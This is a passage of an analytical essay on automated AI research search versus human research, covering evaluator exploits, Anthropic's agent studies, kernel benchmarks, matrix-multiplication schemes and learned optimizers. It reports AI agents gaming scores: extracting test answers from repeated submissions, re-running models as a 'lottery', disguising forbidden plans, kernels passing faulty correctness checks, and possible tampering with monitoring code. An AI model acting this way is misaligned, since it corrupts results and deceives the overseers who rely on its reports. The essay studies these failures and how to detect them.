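ASI-ARCH's 1,773 experiments partly continued a search that human researchers had begun, so that count also leaves out the earlier human trials. A language model classified the sources of the system's design ideas and attributed 51.7% to human papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thinking.

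An automated search logs how many candidates it tried, and that number lets readers estimate how much of the winner's result is likely due to luck. This is an advantage over human tricks, for which nobody knows how many candidates were tried.

But the field's trials also use many evaluators, since different groups write their own code, choose their own data and make different mistakes. An automated search may put every candidate through the same program, so one error can spoil thousands of results, as Li's data leak did. Ten thousand trials with one evaluator are weaker evidence than ten thousand spread over a hundred laboratories. A company could fix this by having separate teams build independent evaluators, so the difference comes from how people organize the search rather than from its size.

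### Volume as a substitute for taste

Research "taste" is a sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic's agents far outperformed the human baseline on one research problem with a good scoring metric, and Anthropic suggests that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for a lack of taste. Agents that can run inexpensive experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have guessed. The bottleneck would then move from having ideas to evaluating them.

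A simple model shows when this works. If a share p of proposals succeed and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one success in N trials is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs 22 trials for a 90% chance of success, while an agent whose ideas work one time in a thousand needs about 2,300. The agent may still finish first if its trials are quick. But its evaluator has to reject about a thousand failures for every success, and if the evaluator has a flaw, the agent has many chances to exploit it.

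Trying many candidates is a poor substitute for good taste when each trial takes a lot of computation. The computation for a training run grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text. By that measure, Liu and colleagues' test with 1.3 billion weights took about 58 times as much computation per model as their search with 150 million. Repeating all 63 trials at the larger size would take as much computation as about 3,600 trials at the smaller one. A brute-force search therefore has to use small models, and its results may not transfer to large ones. Good taste would save the most computation on large models.

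Liu and colleagues also found signs that the quality of candidates matters when their number is fixed. In their full system, each agent had a profile of a scientific field, such as adaptive filtering, and kept private notes. Three versions that each lacked one part of the design tested 65 to 68 candidates, slightly more than the full system, but their best scores were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.76, compared with 1.04 for the full system. The version without scientific profiles stopped improving after the 22nd of 80 rounds. Each version ran only once, so luck could explain much of the difference.

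### Whether anyone needs to read everything

Volume may matter more for oversight than for discovery. Lermen assumes that 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens per second, or about 10¹² tokens a day in total, and that 1,000 researchers each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, or about 10⁸ words a day in total. If one token counts as one word, the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. Lermen expects this ratio to reach a million by 2030 as computing capacity grows.

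The arithmetic is correct, but the writing speed is probably too high. It is a record speed that NVIDIA reported for a single user of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, on the company's Blackwell chips. Agents that run experiments also spend time waiting. Lermen answers that other agents could use the idle capacity, but he also assumes there is enough computing power for all their experiments.

Li's campaign allows a rough check of Lermen's estimate. Each agent went through about 30 research cycles a day. If a cycle took 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, each agent wrote about 300,000 tokens a day, compared with 86 million at Lermen's rate. Even at the lower rate, 10,000 agents would write about 35 times as much as 1,000 people could read, so Lermen's conclusion holds even if his rate is far too high.

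Having many candidates doesn't by itself prevent people from vetting designs, because they never did so by reading everything. Nobody read Shazeer's notes before adopting SwiGLU. Narang and colleagues judged more than 40 Transformer variants by rebuilding and training them, and Santurkar and colleagues tested the theory behind batch normalization with an experiment. A search also discards most of its output. ASI-ARCH cut 1,773 candidates to five, and a few people could read the code of all five in a day or so.

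Lermen's main concern, however, is what the agents do while they work. An agent might misreport a result or tamper with monitoring code, and the design it submits might show no sign of this. Randomly sampling records of the agents' work would catch common problems, however many records there are. If 1% of the records contain a certain fault, a reader who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it. If only one record in a million contains the fault, the reader would have to check about three million to have the same chance. People would need automated monitors to find something that rare, and they would then have to trust the monitors.

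## Selecting designs by their score on the evaluation

An automated search keeps the candidate with the best score. One argument is that a human researcher also wants the idea to make sense, and rechecks a result that seems too good. If so, human research has always had a check that automated search lacks, and designs that only appear to work will get through an automated search more easily.

People may filter designs by distrusting a result when something about it looks wrong. They can't be requiring an explanation, because researchers adopted SwiGLU without one. SwiGLU was an ordinary calculation with a small gain, so they had no reason to distrust it.

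### Three ways a score can mislead

A design can score better than it deserves for several reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the test data | Someone trains a model from hundreds of random starting points and keeps the one that happens to get a few more test questions right | Fresh data from the same source |
| Failing to transfer | A method relies on a skill that only some models have | Other tasks, models and sizes |
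| Exploit | A program writes zeros, and a faulty correctness check accepts them | A different evaluator, or a look at the code |

Exploits are the hardest of these to catch with more testing. A program that passes a faulty check by writing zeros may keep passing on fresh data, because the check is still faulty.

### Nine agents and a single score

Anthropic's study of April 2026 ran into all three failures. Its subject was weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the answers. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

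PGR = (P_method − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

P_weak is the weak teacher's performance, and P_ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000.

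Unlike the two researchers, the agents could invent methods and send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to guide a search rather than to test its result independently.

To test the agents' methods more independently, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to other tasks, in which the student had to judge whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. They traced this failure to the method's reliance on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

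Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The company's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that its PGR was 0.78. It raised the score by half a point, which was not statistically significant. They suspect that the gain was small because they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. The trial shows that one good method failed to transfer on one attempt, but it doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would do.

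Anthropic disqualified two of the agents' exploits. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In the coding task, an agent ran the code against some tests to find out whether it worked.

Both tricks are sensible. Taking the most common answer is a well-known way to improve a language model's math, and any programmer would check code by running it. They count as exploits only because the study was about how a strong model can learn from a weak one, and neither trick used the weak model. A reviewer who considered only whether the ideas were sensible would have accepted both, because rejecting them requires knowing what the score was supposed to measure.

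Other agents exploited the test's scoring. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, changing one prediction moves the accuracy up or down by 0.1 percentage points, and the direction reveals the correct answer. Agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, picked the one that scored highest by luck, used it to train the next generation, and repeated. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search.

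None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Some passed the usual test for shortcuts, which is to try a method on data from a different source. In the coding task, for example, an agent grouped solutions that came from the same language model and worked out which groups were more often correct. Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring methods based on patterns in the mathematics and coding datasets kept working on held-out test questions chosen to be different.

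### A follow-up with more safeguards

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study with stronger protection against such tricks. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduced it. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model. The agents submitted the trained model and never saw the test questions. A separate model read their code before any training began.

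The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent gained nothing from doing well on some benchmarks if it made no progress on another.

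These methods generalized much better than those of the April study. The researchers had withheld one benchmark from the agents for each of the ten behaviours. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks, which would happen about once in 1,000 tries if the methods had no effect. The gains also persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize.

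The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and each agent score was partly luck because it was the best of about 150 methods. For these reasons, Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison.

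The human ideas came from experienced people who had not tested them. On the four behaviours where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents still needed an average of 8.6 hours of automated search to overtake it. A fairer experiment would give people the same feedback as the agents, or score only each agent's first proposal.

The study also shows that a search can make a model worse in ways its score doesn't count. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning methods made the model worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Noise alone would rarely lower all ten results. These methods broke no rule, and the agents had no reason to avoid the damage because it didn't lower their score.

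A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten copied the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan (a few did more than one of these). Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, so the monitor might miss more of them in a future model that does not.

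In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than the April trial at production scale, but the 65% is probably somewhat too high because Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same kind of automated audit used to measure it.

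### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known exploit by a design search became public because a company had announced it as a success. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated search for faster kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Sakana said that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

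Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. Later that month, Sakana admitted that its system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory. The company apologized and promised a revised paper. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a widely used kernel benchmark, describes a trick of this type, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads previously used memory as the kernel's output.

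Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), in September. Their search achieved an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. More than 80 of those tasks had loopholes or wasteful reference code, and when they left these out, the average fell to 1.49.

Two of their examples show how much the inflated results differed. One task applied softmax, an operation that rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1, to lists of only one number. The result before the final steps is always 1, so the kernel used that constant and ran 124 times faster. Another task multiplied a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The reference code did all the multiplications by zero, while the kernel skipped them and ran 51 times faster. That kernel is correct, and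 a competent programmer would have written something similar. Its score is misleading because the benchmark's creators chose a poor reference.

Lange and colleagues also took several kernels that had not gamed the evaluation and tested them on input sizes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed, while one for a more complex block of an image network kept its advantage.

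### From a rare accident to the expected result

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that the evaluator fails to detect, and that candidates are independent. The chance that a search of N candidates contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected number of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 100 |

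The proposer and the evaluator are the same in all three rows. The larger number alone turns a rare accident into the expected result.

Selection makes this worse, because an exploit can outscore every genuine design. Luck raises the best score only slowly as a search grows, but an exploit has no such limit. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested kernels by several language models on KernelBench. The fastest genuine kernel was about 3 times faster than the best standard version, and one exploit scored 283. If exploits always score highest, a search that finds one will return it. A loop like Karpathy's, which builds each proposal on the last success, would then also carry the exploit into later proposals.

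The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the real rate depends on the evaluator. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined 453 AI-written kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after stricter tests, and found four genuine exploits, or about one in 113. This figure can't be used directly in the formula because it is the share among apparent successes rather than all candidates. At that rate, a company that adopted 50 such kernels would have about a 36% chance of adopting at least one exploit.

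The formula also applies to people. If the whole field runs roughly 200,000 trials a year, as estimated in the last section, it would produce 20 exploits a year at the same rate. The argument for a difference in kind therefore holds only if people produce fewer exploits per trial or catch more of them.

### The human record on benchmarks

People have reused the same test sets for years, which gives them many chances to fit the test data. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), closely following the original procedures. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

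An improvement on the old test usually went with a larger improvement on the new one, which is evidence against Gencoglu and colleagues' view that drops like these are a sign of overfitting. If researchers had mostly been fitting the old test, later models should have lost much of their lead on the new one. Recht and his co-authors concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

The size of the drop supports them. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 75% accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Picking the luckiest of a million equally good models would raise the score by at most about one point on average.

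Roelofs and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 100 prediction competitions on the website Kaggle (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). Contestants could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while scores on a hidden part decided the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Human researchers avoid this failure better than their critics expected, but some have used exploits much like those of Anthropic's agents. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) worked out the correct answers for the first stage of a cancer-screening contest from the scores the site returned. He reached fourth place out of 848 without training a model for the task. He did this openly to demonstrate the weakness. Agents later used the same basic idea in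 the weak-to-strong study.

Companies have also tuned models to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Meta then advertised the second-place rank of an experimental version tuned for conversation, while the public version ranked around 32nd. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the paper. In the paper's account, people who understood the purpose of the ranking selected lucky or specially fitted candidates, as an automated search does.

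### Whether human suspicion catches exploits

Agarwal and colleagues give a rare view of how people filter out exploits, because they at first missed one and caught another. KernelBench accepted an output if its numbers were within about 0.01 of the correct ones. One task was a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row must add up to 1, so the correct numbers were around 0.0000025, and an output of zeros would have passed.

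One kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. Another kernel divided each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.741 looked reasonable, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but in both, the researchers' suspicion depended on the size of the score. Someone who read the code or added up a row would have found either error.

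Part of that suspicion can go into the evaluator. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work:

t = max(operations / peak speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The softmax task has 4,096 rows, and each number takes two bytes. The processor must read and write every number once, which moves about 6.4 billion bytes. At the 1.5 trillion bytes per second that Agarwal and colleagues consider achievable, this takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. The evaluator flags any kernel that beats this limit by more than 10%. A check of this kind should catch the kernel that skipped nearly all of its output, but it would probably miss the other kernel, which did read and write the whole table. Checking that every row adds up to 1 would catch both, but somebody has to know that softmax has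 this property and add the check to the evaluator.

People also reject good ideas because they seem implausible. Wen and colleagues say their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. A search limited to ideas the researchers found plausible would have missed those methods, so implausibility may be a better reason to examine a candidate closely than to reject it.

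Agents sometimes have a sense of what a score is for. The agent that described its re-runs as a lottery evidently could tell that they were not improving the model, but it ran them anyway. A human researcher who does the same risks embarrassment when a colleague repeats the experiment. An agent faces no such consequence unless the people running the search add one, for example by rejecting flagged methods, as in the August study.

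### Held-out tests and inspection

Held-out tests can replace human judgement for two of the three failures. Fresh data exposes a design that fits the old test, and new tasks and larger models show whether it transfers. The August study ran both kinds of test, and its results are better evidence than a reviewer's impression would be. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* similarly advises users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, to validate winners on held-out data after the search. A held-out test loses some of its value each time somebody uses it to choose between designs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their withheld benchmarks to decide which methods to test further, so they kept a separate audit for the final check.

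Exploits also need inspection, because the tricks in the April study survived a change of data. Inspection is practical for now because people only have to examine the winning designs. *KernelBench-Verified* used two language models as judges, and both flagged the same six kernels out of 453. People who read those six cleared two as normal programming practice. Hiding the test inputs from the models that wrote the kernels then removed the exploits in the other four. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

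A very large search makes even this harder. In the example with a million candidates, about 100 exploits might rank at the top, and a reviewer would have to reject all of them to reach the best design that isn't an exploit. A reviewer who catches each exploit with 99% probability has a 63% chance of missing at least one. Adding a second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would reduce that to about 1%.

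It is hard to find two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated. Two copies of one language model would probably overlook the same things, and so might two people who read the same code with the same assumptions. It would be safer for the second reviewer to work from a description of the design, rebuild it, and score it with an evaluator that somebody else wrote. Narang and colleagues did much the same when they rebuilt and retested other people's changes to the Transformer.

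## The form a design takes: formula, program, table of numbers or network weights

A reader can rebuild SwiGLU from one line of algebra. Some other designs have no description shorter than the design itself, so a reader can only copy them. The table orders four forms by how much a reader can do with them, from most to least.

| Form | Made by people | Found by automated search | What a reader can do with it |
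|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula | SwiGLU | Lion, after people shortened it | Work an example by hand and change one part at a time |
| Readable program | Most training scripts | Karpathy's 20 edits | Follow the steps and delete a line to see what breaks |
| Table of coefficients | Schemes for multiplying matrices, since 1969 | Newer schemes of the same kind, since 2022 | Check the whole table exactly, without knowing why it has those numbers |
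| Weights of a trained network | None written by hand | Learned optimizers and learning rules | Run it and experiment on it |

For designs in the first three rows, it matters little to the reader whether a person or a machine found them. Lion, which a machine found, is easier to work with than many tables that people have published. The last row is different, because only training produces designs of that kind.

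### Multiplying matrices with fewer products

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method for two 2×2 matrices A and B uses eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, use as their worked example. Two of the seven products are

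ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, because the two copies of a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, and this is the top right entry of the answer. The other five products supply the remaining entries in a similar way. The method saves more work on larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a block of a larger matrix. Multiplying two blocks takes much more arithmetic than adding them, so avoiding one multiplication outweighs a few extra additions. Two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products.

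A scheme of this kind is a table of coefficients. For each product, the table lists how much each entry of A and B contributes to the product, and how much the product contributes to each entry of the answer. A 4×4 scheme with 48 products has 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 coefficients, many of them zero.

Two AI systems from Google DeepMind have found such tables. One of them, AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2022, treated the search as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents matrix multiplication, and each move subtracts one product. If the array reaches zero, the moves together form a correct scheme. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains that the shortest routes to zero are not intuitive. AlphaTensor found a 4×4 scheme that uses 47 products but works only in arithmetic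 where 1 + 1 = 0.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 products that works for ordinary numbers but has complex coefficients, which involve the square root of −1. Its language models rewrote a program that searched for the coefficients by gradient descent, rather than writing the coefficients themselves. AlphaEvolve therefore produced designs in two forms, a program that people could read and the table of coefficients that the program generated.

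### An exact check without an explanation

Anyone can check a table of coefficients completely. Write αₛ(i,j) for the share of entry aᵢⱼ in product s, βₛ(k,l) for the share of bₖₗ, and γₛ(m,n) for the share of product s in entry (m,n) of the answer. The scheme is correct if, for every choice of the six indices,

Σₛ αₛ(i,j) βₛ(k,l) γₛ(m,n) = 1 if i = m, j = k and l = n, and 0 otherwise

These are the Brent equations. Each one requires a term aᵢⱼbₖₗ to appear in an entry of the answer exactly when it should. A 4×4 scheme must satisfy (4 × 4 × 4)² = 4,096 of them, by the general count in *Deflation conjecture and local dimensions of Brent equations* (2023). A computer can check them all almost instantly, and Dumas and colleagues attached to their paper a file that verifies their scheme.

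This check is stronger than any that SwiGLU ever had. The equations cover every possible pair of matrices, so a scheme can't pass by luck or by fitting the test data. SwiGLU has no such equations, because nobody can write down exactly what makes an activation function good. If a task is defined exactly, a reader can therefore trust a table they can't interpret more than a formula they understand. However, a scheme that satisfies the equations may still be slow or magnify rounding errors.

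### Later human work on the 48-product scheme

People improved AlphaEvolve's scheme in both respects. Within about a month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found an equivalent version with ordinary fractions instead of complex numbers. A direct program for it would need 48 products and 1,216 other operations, and they cut the other operations to 315. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a variant with smaller rounding errors. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced the other operations to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (October 2026).

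The last improvement matters a great deal for speed. If a scheme needs a other operations, multiplying two n×n matrices by repeated use of it costs

T(n) = 48 T(n/4) + a (n/4)²

For large n, this is about (1 + a/32) n^2.7925. The constant in front was 10.84 with 315 operations and is 7.375 with 204. The usual version of Strassen's method takes about 6 n^2.8074 operations. Its constant is smaller but its exponent is larger, so by these formulas the 48-product scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. With 315 operations, the crossover would have been around 10¹⁷ rows, far more than any computer could handle. The formulas ignore the time spent moving data, so the practical crossover could be quite different.

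Other researchers have used the tables as starting points. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) began with AlphaEvolve's schemes, moved step by step between related ones, and reduced the number of multiplications for some other matrix sizes. None of this required knowing why the original coefficients worked.

### Testing the claim that no human can explain the coefficients

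ResearchEVO is an automated research system that evolves an algorithm and then writes a paper about it. In an appendix to *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) contrast their system with AlphaEvolve, whose best-known result they describe as "numerical matrix coefficients whose optimality no human can explain". They give no source for this description.

The word "optimality" is a mistake, because nobody has shown that 48 is the minimum. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists the search for a smaller number as an open problem and says few people believe 48 is the best possible.

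The weaker claim, that nobody can explain why these coefficients work, is closer to the truth, but people have found a good deal of structure in them. A symmetry of a scheme is a change of coordinates that only shuffles its products. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic show that a group of 32 such symmetries generates all 48 products from two seed products, 16 from one and 32 from the other. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists 64 symmetries for the scheme. This structure let the researchers look for a version without complex numbers by testing two seeds and four symmetries instead of all 48 products.

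That is still a compact description rather than an explanation. It doesn't predict which other matrix sizes will allow a saving, and Dumas and colleagues say the origins of such symmetries "remain unclear". But they say this about schemes in general, including Strassen's and others that people found. Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore built Strassen's method from symmetries in 2016, 47 years after it was published. Their construction extends to larger n×n matrices, with n³ − n + 1 products. For 4×4 matrices that gives 61, well above 48, so even this account of the best-understood scheme doesn't explain the best results.

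Human researchers were also using computers to produce tables long before AlphaTensor. *A New General-Purpose Method to Multiply 3x3 Matrices Using Only 23 Multiplications* (2011) describes a scheme found by solving 729 Brent equations modulo 2, where only odd and even matter. The researchers then extended the solution to modulo 4 and reported that every solution they had obtained this way so far seemed to work for numbers in general. *Symmetries of matrix multiplication algorithms. I* (2015) describes another common approach, numerical optimization over several hundred variables.

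If Igor Kaporin's result holds, a person found a 48-product scheme before AlphaEvolve did. Epoch AI credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme in complex numbers, but Dumas and colleagues note that Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024. He used nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical method. According to later work they cite, his scheme is not equivalent to AlphaEvolve's and requires complex numbers.

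Zhao and colleagues present their own system's output as the readable alternative. One example is a formula for correcting errors in quantum computers, which multiplies certain weights by 1.5, 1.2 or 1.3 depending on where an error occurs. It reduced the error rate by an average of 0.9% relative to the baseline. A physicist can see what each factor applies to, and can set one to 1 and measure the effect, which is an advantage over a table of 2,304 coefficients. This readable form makes an explanation easier to look for, but the formula doesn't show why the first factor should be 1.5 rather than 1.4.

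### A reinforcement learning rule made of weights

A trained network used as a learning rule has no short description and cannot be checked exactly, unlike a matrix scheme, which is a fixed list of sums and products that can be. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the most prominent example.

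In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. A learning rule turns this experience into changes to the agent's weights. Many rules that people have written train the agent to predict its future reward, or value, v(s), in each situation s. After a reward r and a move to a new situation s′, the rule pushes v(s) towards the target

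r + γ v(s′)

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Using one prediction as part of the target for another is called bootstrapping.

Oh and colleagues replaced the formula for the target with a network. Their agents produce a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, and two further lists of numbers, y and z. The list y depends on the situation, and z on the situation and a possible action. Nobody assigned these lists a meaning. The rule network takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, consisting of its outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It puts out targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent's weights θ then change to reduce

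D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z)

where D measures how far an output is from its target. The full loss also trains some predictions whose meaning people fixed in advance, including an ordinary action value, which is the expected future reward after a given action.

The search has two loops. In the inner loop, many agents learn to play different games, and the rule's weights η determine what they aim for. In the outer loop, the program calculates how a small change in η would have affected the rewards the agents earned after learning, and moves η in the direction that increases them. The design is the rule with its final η, which other researchers can use to train new agents. Most of the agents trained during the search are of no further interest.

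The researchers found one version of the rule, Disco57, by training agents on 57 Atari games. It beat all existing rules on those games, including the one in MuZero, a leading hand-designed system. Its results on other benchmarks are more informative, because the search used the Atari games. Disco57 outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games it had not been trained on. Its score on NetHack, a complex dungeon game, would have placed third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams. Rules improved as the researchers added more varied environments and more computation, while a rule discovered on simple grid puzzles did worse on Atari.

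Oh and colleagues also found that the predictions y and z often spiked shortly before important events, such as a large reward or a change in how certain the agent was about its next action. The predictions contained information about these events that the policy and the value did not. The rule had also learned to bootstrap. Its targets depended on the agent's later predictions, and performance fell when the researchers removed that dependence.

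So part of the rule uses a principle that human researchers already knew, but applies it to quantities nobody had named. Experiments support this explanation, and it goes further than what Shazeer could say about SwiGLU. Users can't yet use it to predict in which new environments the rule will fail.

People also did much of the design. They chose the rule's inputs and required it to work by setting targets for predictions, so the search could not find a method that learned in an entirely different way. The outer loop also made many small improvements, which makes a sudden conceptual leap unlikely.

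### Learned optimizers and familiar mechanisms

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried the same approach on optimizers in *VeLO*. They trained a network to do the job of AdamW or Lion, taking in gradients and outputting changes to another network's weights. Training covered thousands of small learning tasks and used about 4,000 TPU-months, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month. On a benchmark of 83 tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and usually beat a strong hand-designed optimizer tuned with 1,000 trials per task. They also reported that it did poorly on models with more than about 500 million weights and on very long training runs, both of which went beyond its training.

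In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on a standard industry benchmark and got less favourable results. They found, without needing to interpret any of its weights, that VeLO did have a setting that needed tuning for each problem and was no faster than competing optimizers at reducing the training loss.

Reading the weights is not hopeless either. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Engineering Learned Optimizers Reveals Known and Novel Mechanisms*, trained optimizers on small problems, such as separating two groups of points, and studied what they had learned. Each optimizer was a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers h as its memory and updates it with every new gradient g. Near a resting point h*, its behaviour is approximately

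h(t+1) − h* = J (h(t) − h*) + K g(t)

where J and K are matrices that the researchers could calculate. Suppose J has an eigenvalue of 0.9. Then a gradient's effect along the matching direction shrinks to 0.9 of its size at the next step, 0.81 at the one after, and so on. This is momentum, as in AdamW and Lion.

In other experiments, the researchers fed in larger and larger gradients and found that the step size stopped growing, which amounts to gradient clipping, a common human safeguard. When they fed in zeros, the memory still drifted over time, which changed later step sizes, like a conventional learning-rate schedule. They also found a form of learning-rate adaptation that they considered new.

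The result shows that a design can use mostly familiar methods even when its form is unreadable. On the product test, a person who saw only the weights would immediately identify the optimizer as machine-made, while a person who saw only its behaviour might take it for a well-tuned human design. The result doesn't show that VeLO could be analysed in the same way, because these optimizers were far smaller and the analysis suits small memories best.

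Researchers have also turned a learned rule back into a formula. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues trained a small network as one part of a reinforcement learning rule. They plotted its output and wrote a short formula that imitated the main features and performed similarly. They could do this because they had kept the network's task simple enough to plot.

### Whether network weights are a difference in kind

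Of the four forms, network weights are the strongest candidate for a difference in kind. Nobody writes a learning rule of many thousands of weights by hand, and decades of trying wouldn't produce one. A person can think of SwiGLU and then test it, but nobody thinks up a particular setting of thousands of numbers.

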